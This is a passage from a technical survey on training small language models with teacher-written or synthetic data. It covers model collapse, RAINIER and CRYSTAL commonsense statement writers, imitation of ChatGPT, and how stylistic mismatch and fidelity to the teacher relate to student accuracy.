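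Later work qualified this result. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is unavoidable when models train only on synthetic data, but developers can limit it by adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing the real data. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) adds that accumulating data this way cannot make models better from one round to the next. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that research on mixtures of real and synthetic data has found that a small synthetic share does harm in some settings, while in others synthetic data is harmless or even useful.

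Counting how many outputs fall into each category may not reveal losses within a category. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators for six rounds on a mixture of real and synthetic pictures of clothing, with random noise added to some synthetic examples. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

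*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) proved that one early omission can become permanent. Suppose a model trains on batches of 100 examples, and each draw has a 1% chance of picking a particular rare example. The first batch, which has only true labels, misses it 37% of the time. The model must then guess its label, and might guess wrong half the time. In every later batch, the previous model supplies a share α of the labels and the rest are true. The model always chooses the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on all the data so far, so it keeps the wrong answer as long as wrong labels for the rare example outnumber true ones.

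The wrong labels' lead over the true labels is a random walk that goes up by one with probability α and down by one with probability 1 − α. When α is above one half, the chance that the walk rises at once and never returns to zero is 2α − 1. When 75% of labels come from the model, α is 0.75 and this chance is 50%, so in this example the model has about a 9% chance (0.37 × 0.5 × 0.5) of never correcting its mistake. When α is one half or less, the true labels eventually catch up.

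Amin and colleagues also proved that other algorithms can recover at any α below 1. One of them looks for labels that contradict the previous model, since those must be true. The proofs don't account for how much computation the algorithms need, and the method depends on true labels continuing to arrive, which doesn't happen for a student trained only on its teacher's text.

### When an omission limits transfer

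A subject the teacher leaves out lowers the student's score only on tasks that need it. Suppose a student is right 90% of the time on cases its training covered and 30% of the time on cases it did not. If the missing cases make up 2% of a familiar test, the student scores 88.8%, and the gap is barely visible. If they make up half of a new test, the student scores 60%.

*Understanding and Improving Lexical Choice in Non-Autoregressive Translation* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured this kind of hidden loss by comparing English–German models trained on human translations with models trained on a stronger model's translations of the same sentences. Distillation raised the standard-sized model's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, from 27.3 to 27.8. But the average probability the model gave to the correct translation of rare words fell from 72.5% to 68.4%.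 A smaller model gained 1.9 BLEU points and lost 2.5 percentage points on rare words.

In the same paper's human-written Chinese–English data, the name Newmarket appeared three times. The teacher translated it as "Newmargot", "Newmarquette" and "Newmarquite", so the distilled data had no correct example. For another type of student, adding information from the human translations early in training raised the score on rare words from 68.4% to 72.4%, close to the teacher's 73.0%. Ding and colleagues suspected that losing rare words would also harm performance in other domains, but left testing this for later work.

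The most direct evidence on unfamiliar tests comes from Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*. They had one teacher write a pool of 1.5 million maths problems with solutions and trained copies of a small Llama model on subsets of equal size that varied in diversity. To measure diversity, they calculated the direction in which each example would push a small model's parameters. They then computed

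$$\text{G-Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

where λ<sub>i</sub> is the share of the variation that lies along direction *i*. Four equal shares give a score of 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6, because most examples teach similar things.

This score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the students' performance on seven maths benchmarks that were not used to write the problems. On such benchmarks, training on 10,000 varied examples often worked better than training on 100,000 less varied ones. On new problems of the kinds the teacher had started from, diversity mattered less and the number of examples mattered more. This is the pattern to expect if omissions limit transfer more than performance on familiar tasks.

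The type of variety also mattered. Jung and colleagues built one set from 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas (descriptions of imaginary people that prompt the teacher to vary the topic), and another from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. With 10,000 examples in each set, students trained on the first reached 55% of the accuracy of a model trained on the whole pool, and students trained on the second reached 38%. Increasing the second set to 50,000 examples raised this only to 42%. The second set had scored as more varied on a common diversity measure based on the meaning of the text. It was missing ways of solving problems, and its new topics did not make up for them.

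The benchmarks were all mathematical, so the experiment does not test whether students generalise to a new domain. Jung and colleagues controlled for quality by using the same teacher for every subset, but the narrow and varied subsets may still have had different error rates. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) found that even highly diverse model-written data harmed performance when its distribution had shifted away from the real task.

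Filtering generated examples may add to the gaps on specialised tasks. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026) reports that when developers replaced most of small models' real data with generated data, performance dropped most on extracting biomedical information and on recognising narrow categories of names. Only 3% and 24% of the generated examples for those tasks passed quality control, compared with more than 60% on every other task. The tasks may have been harder, so the low pass rates do not prove that missing examples caused the drops.

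Developers who know what is missing from the training data can ask the teacher model to write it. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes synthetic patient cases that a model wrote from the signs and symptoms of particular diseases. Real case reports covered 3.5% of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and the synthetic cases raised coverage to 32.84%. A model trained on synthetic cases alone diagnosed 39.08% of test cases correctly, compared with 37.58% for one trained on real reports.

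## Transfer to new commonsense tasks

RAINIER, the small model that writes a helpful statement for each commonsense question, provides one test of whether faults in teacher-written knowledge limit transfer. Its developers compared it with its teacher, GPT-3, on the datasets it was trained on and on four new ones. In their main comparison, the student's statements helped slightly more than the teacher's on the training datasets but much less on the new ones.

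### How RAINIER learned to write helpful statements

Liu and colleagues used three models. The teacher was Curie, a GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters. The student started as T5-large, which has 0.77 billion. A third model, UnifiedQA-large, answered the questions and never changed during training. The student's task was to write statements that would help UnifiedQA-large choose the right answer, and it learned in three steps:

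1. Curie wrote up to 20 silver statements for each question in eight datasets. Its prompt contained five worked examples from the dataset in question. Four of the datasets cover school science (OpenBookQA, ARC, AI2Science and QASC), and the others cover general knowledge, physical tasks, social situations and sentences with a missing name or noun.
2. The student trained to reproduce Curie's statements.
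3. The student wrote its own statements for questions from the same datasets, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to write those that earned a high reward.

The reward depends on the answering model's margin, *M*. This is its score for the right answer minus its score for the best wrong answer, where a score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. For a question *q* and a statement *k*, the reward is

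$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh M(q,k) - \tanh M(q)\right]$$

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose UnifiedQA-large at first picks pork on the cow question, with a margin of −1, and "Cows produce milk" raises the margin to +1. The reward is 0.76. A statement that raises the margin from 2 to 3 gets only 0.02, because the model already had the right answer. A statement that turns a right answer into a wrong one gets a negative reward. The researchers also subtracted a penalty when the student's wording drifted too far from what it had learned in the second step, to keep its statements fluent.

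This reward can partly make up for faults in silver knowledge. The datasets have gold answers even though they lack gold statements, so the reward adds information that doesn't come from the teacher. It can teach the student to stop writing "Cows eat grass", which is true but doesn't help. However, the formula doesn't measure truth. If "Cow horns are full of milk" led UnifiedQA-large to the right answer, it would earn the same reward as a true statement with the same effect.

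### The student compared with its teacher

For each test question, the student wrote ten statements. UnifiedQA-large answered once with no statement and once with each of the ten, and its most confident answer was taken as final. Curie's statements were sampled and used in the same way, so the differences between student and teacher cannot come from decoding. The table gives UnifiedQA-large's accuracy.

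| Dataset | No statement | Curie's statements | RAINIER's statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (seen) | 61.43% | 66.34% | 67.24% |
| QASC (seen) | 43.09% | 53.24% | 54.97% |
| PhysicalIQA (seen) | 63.66% | 64.25% | 65.67% |
| SocialIQA (seen) | 53.84% | 58.29% | 57.01% |
| Winogrande (seen) | 53.35% | 55.56% | 56.91% |
| **Average, seen** | 55.07% | 59.54% | 60.36% |
| NumerSense (unseen) | 26.50% | 38.00% | 30.00% |
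| RiddleSense (unseen) | 28.11% | 35.65% | 30.07% |
| QuaRTz (unseen) | 68.75% | 69.01% | 70.31% |
| HellaSwag (unseen) | 35.00% | 37.33% | 35.73% |
| **Average, unseen** | 39.59% | 45.00% | 41.53% |

Statements from Curie, the teacher, raised accuracy by 4.5 points on the seen datasets and 5.4 on the unseen ones. Statements from RAINIER, the student, raised it by 5.3 and 1.9 points respectively. The student therefore helped more than its teacher on the seen datasets, but only about a third as much on the unseen ones.

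The seen average leaves out OpenBookQA, ARC and AI2Science, three of the eight training datasets. On these three, RAINIER's statements lowered UnifiedQA-large's scores by 0.6 to 1.6 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that UnifiedQA-large had little to gain because it had already trained on them, but Curie's statements did help on ARC and AI2Science. ARC and AI2Science each have two parts, so the eight datasets give ten scores. The average of all ten is 60.4% with no statement, 63.0% with Curie's and 62.6% with RAINIER's, so the student came close to its teacher on seen tasks but did not beat it.

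On the unseen datasets, the student scored 3.5 points below its teacher on average, almost entirely because of NumerSense, a missing-number test (8.0 points behind), and RiddleSense, a set of riddles (5.6 points behind). The student beat its teacher on QuaRTz, which asks how one quantity affects another, often in science. Half of the student's training datasets were about science, so it may have transferred best to the most familiar material, but four datasets are too few to establish a pattern. All the NumerSense scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of about 200 questions. The 8-point gap would then amount to about 16 questions, and chance could account for part of it.

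The researchers also removed steps from the training to see what each contributed.

| Source of the statements | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 55.07% | 39.59% |
| T5-large with neither imitation nor reinforcement learning | 53.29% | 36.72% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.68% | 36.83% |
| Imitation only | 57.00% | 40.70% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning (RAINIER) | 60.36% | 41.53% |

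Imitation alone gave the student 43% of Curie's benefit on seen datasets and 21% on unseen ones. Reinforcement learning then added 3.4 points on the seen datasets, which supplied the rewards, but only 0.8 on unseen ones. Without the silver statements, reinforcement learning left the student writing statements that made UnifiedQA-large perform worse.

The form of the reward also affected accuracy. Rewarding the student simply for raising the probability of the right answer gave slightly higher accuracy on seen datasets (60.69%) and lower accuracy on unseen ones (40.91%) than the version the researchers kept. Across five versions of the reward, unseen accuracy ranged from 39.86% to 41.53%. The researchers point to the better generalisation of the version they kept. If the unseen scores influenced that choice, the 41.53% slightly overstates how well the method generalises.

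### What the statements were like

Three language-processing experts rated the statements that UnifiedQA-large had relied on, for up to 100 questions from each of eight datasets, five seen and three unseen. They judged 64% factually correct and 25% false, and could not settle the other 11% for reasons such as ambiguity or cultural differences. They rated 58% of the statements helpful and 24% harmful.

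Of at most 800 rated statements, 420 had corrected a wrong answer and 246 had made a right answer wrong. The sample must therefore consist mainly of statements that changed an answer, and RAINIER's typical output could be either more or less accurate than the sample. The experts considered 84% of the 420 helpful and 62% of the 246 harmful, so the statements usually affected the answering model in ways a person would understand.

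Some of RAINIER's faulty statements match the question but don't help answer it. For the riddle "What has a head at night but not in the morning?" (a pillow), it wrote "Sleeping animals have a head at night." For a question about a runner who developed a sore knee during a race, it wrote that he "was not able to run the race".

These ratings don't show where the false statements came from, because Liu and colleagues did not have experts rate the statements that Curie, or the student before reinforcement learning, wrote for the same questions. The student could have copied errors from Curie, produced new ones because it was too small to store the facts, or learned in the third step that some false statements work.

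Developers can also screen statements for truth before passing them to the answering model. *Counterfactual Samples Constructing and Training for Commonsense Statements Estimation* (2024) describes an earlier filter that keeps only statements with a plausibility score above 0.5. The paper finds that filtering GPT-3's statements with a new scoring method improves the answers. Such filtering addresses the part of quality that RAINIER's reward does not measure, but a plausibility filter would still accept "Cows eat grass".

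### Why the student fell behind on new tasks

Faulty silver statements may explain the student's weak results on unseen datasets, but Curie may also have had help that the student lacked. Liu and colleagues describe their GPT-3 prompts as specific to each task, but their appendix prints prompts only for the eight training datasets. For NumerSense, Curie probably received a prompt like the one in the group's earlier paper, *Generated Knowledge Prompting*, which asks for "numerical facts about objects" and includes worked examples about penguins' wings and the number of feet in a yard. If so, Curie had examples for a task that was new to the student. A fairer test would give Curie only the prompts from the training datasets.

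The student's size probably matters more. In the earlier paper, GPT-3 models of four sizes generated statements for NumerSense, and T5-11B used them to answer the questions. Statements from the 175-billion-parameter model raised accuracy by 10.5 points, and those from the 6.7-billion model raised it by 5.0. Statements from the 1.3-billion and 0.4-billion models made no significant difference. Small models store fewer facts, and NumerSense depends on exact ones. RAINIER has 0.77 billion parameters, so its small gain on NumerSense is about what we would expect from a model of its size, even if every silver statement it trained on had been true.

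The answering model is a less likely cause. Curie's statements raised UnifiedQA-large's accuracy on unseen datasets by 5.4 points, so the model could use good statements on unfamiliar tasks. Liu and colleagues also gave RAINIER's statements to four other models, including one about four times the student's size, and all four improved, so the student had not learned to write statements that suit only UnifiedQA-large.

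### Larger students

CRYSTAL, the 2023 successor to RAINIER, tests the effect of size more directly. Liu and colleagues combined the writer and the answering model into one student and trained it at three sizes. The student first learned to imitate statements from the largest GPT-3 model and to answer questions with their help. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for statements that improved its own answers. For comparison, they trained models of the same sizes to answer the same questions without writing any statements.

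| Student size (parameters) | Seen: direct | Seen: CRYSTAL | Unseen: direct | Unseen: CRYSTAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 billion | 65.07% | 66.74% | 60.93% | 62.95% |
| 3 billion | 75.84% | 78.33% | 67.73% | 72.06% |
| 11 billion | 82.49% | 84.58% | 76.83% | 80.37% |

CRYSTAL's advantage over the direct models was 1.7 to 2.5 points on the ten seen datasets and 2.0 to 4.3 points on the fifteen unseen ones. This is partly because the direct models had more room to improve on unseen datasets. From the smallest model size to the largest, CRYSTAL removed 5%, 10% and 12% of the direct models' errors on seen datasets, and 5%, 13% and 15% on unseen ones. By either measure, CRYSTAL, which had learned from silver statements, kept its full advantage on new tasks.

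This does not contradict the RAINIER result, because RAINIER fell short of its teacher, whereas CRYSTAL outperformed a model that writes no statements. The researchers did not test how much GPT-3's own statements would have helped on the fifteen unseen datasets, so CRYSTAL might also have fallen well short of its teacher.

On NumerSense, CRYSTAL's advantage over the direct model again grew with model size. The smallest CRYSTAL scored 23.0%, the same as the direct model. At 3 billion parameters CRYSTAL scored 28.5% against 20.0%, and at 11 billion it scored 41.5% against 30.5%. This fits the GPT-3 results, but a larger CRYSTAL may also be better at using statements, and the experiment does not separate that from writing better ones.

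CRYSTAL's gains varied widely across the unseen datasets. At 11 billion parameters, it gained 15.0 points on PROST (a test of physical reasoning about objects), 11.0 on NumerSense and 10.5 on Com2Sense (a set of paired true and false statements). These three datasets accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain. CRYSTAL gained nothing or lost slightly on five others, including QuaRTz, where RAINIER had done well.

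Removing reinforcement learning lowered CRYSTAL's score on seen datasets by only 0.5 to 0.6 points. Most of its advantage there came from the first stage of training, whereas RAINIER's came mostly from reinforcement learning. The test covered only seen datasets, so there is no evidence on whether reinforcement learning helped CRYSTAL transfer to new ones.

It is also uncertain whether the content of the statements produced the gains. Three experts examined 100 of CRYSTAL's answers, four from each dataset, and found that the statement gave real support to the answer in 34% of cases and merely restated it in 19%. In the other 47%, the statement was on the right topic but couldn't support an answer, repeated the question, was irrelevant, or contradicted the answer. For one question, CRYSTAL correctly wrote that an anemometer measures wind speed and direction, then answered that it measures air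 pressure. CRYSTAL also combines the results from ten statements for each question, while the direct model answers only once, so some of CRYSTAL's advantage may come from answering several times.

Model size had a far larger effect than the statements did. Increasing the direct model from 0.77 billion to 11 billion parameters raised its accuracy on unseen datasets by 15.9 points. Large models have since scored well above RAINIER. *From Data to Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) reports that language models answered 71% to 90% of questions correctly across eleven commonsense datasets. Experiments on commonsense transfer therefore matter mostly to developers who need a small model.

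### Students of human-written knowledge

If student models trained on human-written knowledge also transfer poorly, faults in the teacher's text are unlikely to be the main cause. For *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) paid people to explain the right answers to CommonsenseQA questions. They trained GPT, an early OpenAI model, to write similar explanations, which a second model, BERT, read while answering. On a held-back part of CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 72.6%.

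The trained writer then generated explanations for two new datasets, and BERT trained on the new questions with these explanations attached. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 84.2% to 83.6% on SWAG, which asks what happens next in a scene, and from 89.8% to 89.5% on Story Cloze, which asks for the right ending to a story. For a story about a man who makes his own pickles, the explanation was "pickles are the only thing that can be found in a jar."

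Human authorship did not guarantee transfer. But the explanations were hardly gold, since a single worker wrote each one and many were still poor after quality checks. The writer's explanations lowered accuracy even on CommonsenseQA, from 56.7% to 55.7%, in a harder version with five choices instead of three. BERT had also trained on SWAG and Story Cloze and already did well on them, so it had less to gain. CRYSTAL, which learned from silver statements, beat the direct model on both datasets at every size without training on either. The models are too different for a fair comparison of human and machine text.

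*CAR* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) makes a closer comparison, between models trained on ATOMIC, an earlier version of the human-written corpus of if-then triples, and the same models trained on ATOMIC-10x, which GPT-3 wrote. For both corpora, a program turned each triple into a multiple-choice question, with the event and relation as the question, the inference as the right answer, and inferences about other events as the wrong answers. The models then answered questions from five datasets they had not been trained on.

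| Model and training triples | aNLI | CommonsenseQA | PhysicalIQA | SocialIQA | Winogrande | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, GPT-3's triples | 70.8% | 59.4% | 72.1% | 58.5% | 58.3% | 63.8% |
| RoBERTa-Large, human triples | 70.8% | 64.2% | 72.1% | 63.1% | 59.2% | 65.9% |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large, GPT-3's triples | 75.1% | 71.6% | 79.0% | 59.7% | 71.7% | 71.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large, human triples | 76.0% | 67.0% | 78.0% | 62.1% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

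The human triples gave a higher average for both models, by 2.1 points for RoBERTa and 0.4 for DeBERTa. However, SocialIQA is based on ATOMIC, which gives the human triples an unfair advantage. Without SocialIQA, the human triples lead by only 1.4 points for RoBERTa, and GPT-3's lead by 0.1 for DeBERTa. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3's triples were 4.8 points worse than the human ones for RoBERTa but 4.6 points better for DeBERTa. The choice of student changed the result more than the source of the triples did.

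GPT-3's corpus is also about ten times as large, which may have made up for lower quality per triple. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by adding a sample of GPT-3's triples to the human ones, which raised DeBERTa's average score from 71.8% to 72.4%. Adding the same number of triples made by generalising the human ones instead, for example by replacing "play a football game" with "a tiring event", raised it to 73.9%.

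Lower accuracy doesn't explain the difference in this experiment, since experts judged 95.7% of the GPT-3 triples plausible, compared with 90.0% of the generalised ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that many of GPT-3's inferences, such as a person feeling happy, are so vague that they fit almost any event. When the program uses one as a wrong answer to another question, it is often right there too, and the student learns to reject it. In their sample, 42.7% of the questions from GPT-3's triples had a plausible answer marked as wrong, compared with 22.7% for the generalised triples. But the rate for the original human triples was even higher, at 45.7%, so vagueness alone can't explain why GPT-3's triples added so little. They also found that GPT-3's triples were easier for the student to learn, which may mean that the triples contained less that was new to it.

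The subjects that training knowledge covers can matter as much as whether a person or a model wrote it. *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering* (2020) trained RoBERTa-Large on questions from either ATOMIC or a combination of other existing knowledge bases, including ConceptNet. In one comparison, ATOMIC gave the better result on SocialIQA by 4.6 points, and the combination did better by 5.3 points on CommonsenseQA, which was built from ConceptNet. Matching the subject of the knowledge to the subject of the test therefore made more difference than the choice between human and GPT-3 triples did on average in CAR.

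The ideal experiment requires people to write gold statements for the same questions that the teacher annotated, which neither CAR nor the RAINIER experiments did. QASC would allow a small version of this experiment because it has two gold facts per question. Researchers could train one copy of a student to write those facts and another to write GPT-3's statements, then compare them on NumerSense, RiddleSense and the other unseen datasets. Earlier tests with QASC used the gold facts only to help a model answer QASC questions, not to train a student.

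### Gold knowledge and transfer between tasks

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2022), in *CIKQA*, did compare gold and imperfect knowledge across tasks, although their imperfect knowledge came from existing knowledge bases and not from a teacher model. They turned four kinds of commonsense test into two-choice questions:

- **HardPCR**, which asks what a pronoun refers to.
- **CommonsenseQA**, with one wrong answer instead of four.
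- **COPA**, which asks for the cause or effect of an event.
- **ATOMIC**, with its triples rewritten as questions.

A program retrieved related facts for each question from three knowledge bases. Five people then judged whether the facts were enough to answer the question, and the researchers called them gold if at least four said they were. By the paper's counts, 3,007 of the 14,599 questions (21%) had gold knowledge, although its text gives the share as 16.69%.

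The researchers trained BERT on the questions with the facts written out as sentences. When training and test questions came from the same mixture of tasks, BERT scored 74.3% on all questions and 85.5% on only those with gold knowledge. With gold knowledge, it reached 80.9% after training on just ten questions. The researchers then trained it on one task and tested it on another.

| Trained on | Tested on | All questions | Gold questions only |
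|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | ATOMIC | 70.6% | 91.1% |
| COPA | ATOMIC | 63.0% | 76.1% |
| ATOMIC | CommonsenseQA | 76.7% | 93.8% |
| ATOMIC | COPA | 73.3% | 87.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | COPA | 56.7% | 75.0% |
| COPA | CommonsenseQA | 58.3% | 87.5% |

Gold knowledge raised the average of these six results from 66.4% to 85.1%. This 18.7-point gain is larger than the 11.2-point gain on tasks within the mixture, as expected if knowledge quality limits transfer more than it limits performance on familiar tasks.

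The evidence is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. Only 59 CommonsenseQA questions and 78 COPA questions had gold knowledge, and the researchers kept a tenth of each task for testing, so those gold scores are based on about six and eight questions. The ATOMIC scores are more reliable, with about 220 gold test questions, but the models had trained on only about 50 to 60 gold examples. Questions with gold knowledge might also be easier, but this explains only a small part of the gains of 13 and 21 points, because BERT without any facts scored just 3 to 4 points higher on gold ATOMIC questions than on all of them.

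"Gold" in this experiment means both accurate and sufficient, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of relevance and coverage. The models also received gold facts during the test, whereas a student such as RAINIER has to write its own. The gains therefore show how much a model benefits from being given the right facts on an unfamiliar task, but not whether training on gold knowledge teaches it to produce such facts.

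Gold knowledge made little difference whenever HardPCR was the training task or the test task. Average accuracy across those six combinations was 51.8% on all questions and 53.4% on gold ones, where guessing would give 50%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning needed to resolve a pronoun, in which the model must fit the people or things in the sentence into the facts and sometimes weigh conflicting facts. Models that had learned to find a relevant fact on one task could not do this, even when given all the necessary facts.

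## Transfer when the student imitates a general-purpose model

RAINIER and CRYSTAL learned one skill, writing a short statement that helps with a commonsense question. In early 2023, many developers instead tried to copy a teacher's whole range of abilities by fine-tuning small open models on answers that ChatGPT and similar models had given to all kinds of requests. These students, such as Alpaca and Vicuna, were so fluent that some of their makers reported near parity with the original. Most benchmarks test such students on unfamiliar tasks, because their training conversations cover whatever users happened to ask.

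### Imitating ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested how much of ChatGPT's ability such students had acquired. They trained GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion, on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. The main training set combined about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a published collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers.

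Seventy-one crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends but favoured ChatGPT slightly more. Adding more training data soon stopped improving the ratings.

The benchmark results were much worse. Training on the broad conversations didn't improve accuracy on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), HumanEval (programming problems) or Natural Questions (short factual questions), and adding more conversations sometimes lowered it.

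For comparison, the researchers also built a narrow training set of 6,000 question-answer pairs. They took ten pairs from Natural Questions, showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked for similar ones. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions.

| Model | No imitation | Broad conversations | Narrow question-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20% | 15% | 27% |
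| ChatGPT | 31% | – | – |

The narrow set closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT, while the broad set widened the gap by 5 points.

### Style without the facts

Gudibande and colleagues attribute the contrast between ratings and benchmarks to the students having learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. To measure style, they compared each student's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same requests. They also compared ChatGPT's answers with a second sample of its own answers, to see how close a perfect imitator would come.

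| Measure | LLaMA, no imitation | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The student closed almost all of the gap on most of these measures. Most of the change came early, and after 20 million tokens 99% of its answers already sounded authoritative.

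One prompt was about how actor-critic algorithms, a family of reinforcement learning methods, improve on an older method called REINFORCE. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct. The student's answer had the same opening, the same kind of list and the same closing summary, but it was completely wrong. For example, it described REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject could easily prefer such an answer.

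The students usefully copied ChatGPT's way of declining requests, so they produced less toxic text as their imitation data increased. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitation is a good way to teach a strong base model a style of answering without paying people to write examples.

### Why factual accuracy did not follow

Errors in ChatGPT's text can't explain most of the result. ChatGPT answered only 31% of Natural Questions correctly, and the researchers describe no check on the accuracy of the 6,000 pairs it wrote, yet those pairs raised both students' scores. ChatGPT was the teacher for both training sets, but one helped and the other did harm, so the difference must come mainly from what the sets contained.

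Thin coverage fits the pattern better. When the researchers sorted 50 of the ShareGPT requests by hand, they classed only 16% as general question-answering. Most of the others asked for things such as creative writing, code or brainstorming. Such data gives a student little practice at recalling facts, however accurate the answers are. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the choice of training set made a 12-point difference.

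The weak base model also limited performance. Going from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters added 3 points without imitation and 5 points with either training set. Gudibande and colleagues note that their imitation data was about a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data, so it could not supply the knowledge that ChatGPT had and LLaMA lacked. They conclude that developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation. They also warn that copying a more knowledgeable teacher may train a student to guess, and later experiments with unknown facts confirmed this.

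Part of the change may come from the form of the answers. The standard score for Natural Questions counts an answer as right only if it matches a short reference. One of the ten starting questions is who sang "Who Wants to Be a Millionaire" in the film *High Society*. "Frank Sinatra" matches the reference, but a friendly paragraph about him may not. The broad conversations taught students to write paragraphs, and the narrow pairs taught them to answer in a few words. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the conversational style conflicted with the benchmarks. The 5-point fall and the 7-point rise may therefore overstate how much the students' factual knowledge changed.

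Later work with stronger models supports the finding about narrow imitation. In *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues (2024) had a 405-billion-parameter Llama model write training answers for particular tasks, such as summarising or mathematics. Training on these answers significantly improved students with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and on some datasets the students matched the accuracy the teacher reached without worked examples.

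### When another model's style lowers the score

Experiments in 2026 gave stronger evidence that style alone can lower scores. Researchers fine-tuned several open models on other models' answers to Alpaca's general instructions, then tested them on 200 problems from each of four unrelated benchmarks. The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU and an instruction-following test, but some did much worse on two sets of mathematics problems that need long reasoning. This happened even when the teacher was a much stronger model, and removing the few mathematics problems from the Alpaca data made no difference.

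The students still had the ability. A little further training on general chat answers, which each student had written before it was trained on the teacher's text, usually restored most of its score. These answers were unrelated to the benchmarks, so they could not have corrected any false beliefs about mathematics. Starting a student's solution with a few words from its original version also helped. The researchers tentatively suggest that the students had picked up a way of writing out their reasoning that they used badly. One student, for example, had stopped writing mathematics in its usual notation.

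Another test supports this explanation. Half of the student's training data was the teacher's answers, and the prompts had one label for that half and a different label for the rest. After training, the student did badly only when the prompt contained the teacher's label. If the training had damaged its knowledge, it would have done badly with both labels.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, came closer to holding the content fixed. They had GPT-4.1 and the student, Qwen3.5-4B, each rewrite the same set of GPT-4.1 answers. The student kept more of its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, when it trained on its own rewrites than when it trained on GPT-4.1's. Rewrites by Anthropic's stronger Sonnet 5 also lowered the score, while rewrites by a larger Qwen model preserved it about as well as the student's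 own. The rewriter's similarity to the student therefore seems to have mattered more than its ability.

Qwen3-32B's GPQA score had fallen after training on text by Claude Opus. They also found that mixing in the student's own answers to general instructions recovered most of the loss. Sonnet's answers to the same instructions did not, so the benefit depended on which model wrote the answers, not on the extra practice.

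Training on model-written text can improve a student without teaching it anything new. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) describes base models trained on text generated with no prompt, task or filtering. The paper's proposed explanation is that light training of this kind brings out abilities the student already had from pretraining, provided that the source and the student are well matched.

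These results make benchmark scores harder to interpret. A student that does badly on an unseen task after distillation may have learned falsehoods, missed a subject or adopted an awkward style. Researchers could check for a style problem by giving the student a little of its own earlier text and testing it again. Any remaining drop in performance is better evidence of a fault in the training knowledge.

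### Resembling the teacher and being right

If a student can copy the surface of its teacher's answers without the substance, high fidelity to the teacher does not guarantee accuracy. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) examined the relationship between fidelity and accuracy on 14 reasoning tasks and 5 instruction-following tasks in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*. Their students came mainly from the Qwen 2.5 family and had between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They compared each student with a copy trained on the same dataset without a teacher.

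Distillation helped small students most. It improved the 0.5-billion-parameter model's performance by 10.4% in mathematics and 7.8% in commonsense reasoning, but the 7-billion-parameter model's by only 0.2% and 1.9%. The largest teacher was not always the best. Qwen-1.5B, for instance, did best with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, although a 14-billion-parameter one was available.

Ramesh and colleagues measured two kinds of resemblance between student and teacher. Agreement is the share of questions on which both give the same final answer, and fidelity is the overlap in wording between their reasoning. They then computed each measure's rank correlation with the students' results, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. For agreement, the correlations ranged from −0.63 to −0.09 on the six mathematics tasks and from −0.32 to 0.21 on the commonsense tasks, where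 none was statistically significant. Fidelity had almost no relationship with results in mathematics, where its correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.01.

A negative correlation looks strange, since agreeing with a good teacher should usually mean being right. It can happen when students copy the teacher's mistakes to different degrees. Suppose a teacher answers 80 of 100 questions correctly:

- Student A gives the same answer on 85 questions, made up of 70 that the teacher got right and 15 that it got wrong. If it gets the rest wrong too, it scores 70%.
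- Student B gives the same answer on only 75 questions, of which the teacher got 72 right and 3 wrong. If it also solves 10 of the teacher's other mistakes, it scores 82%.

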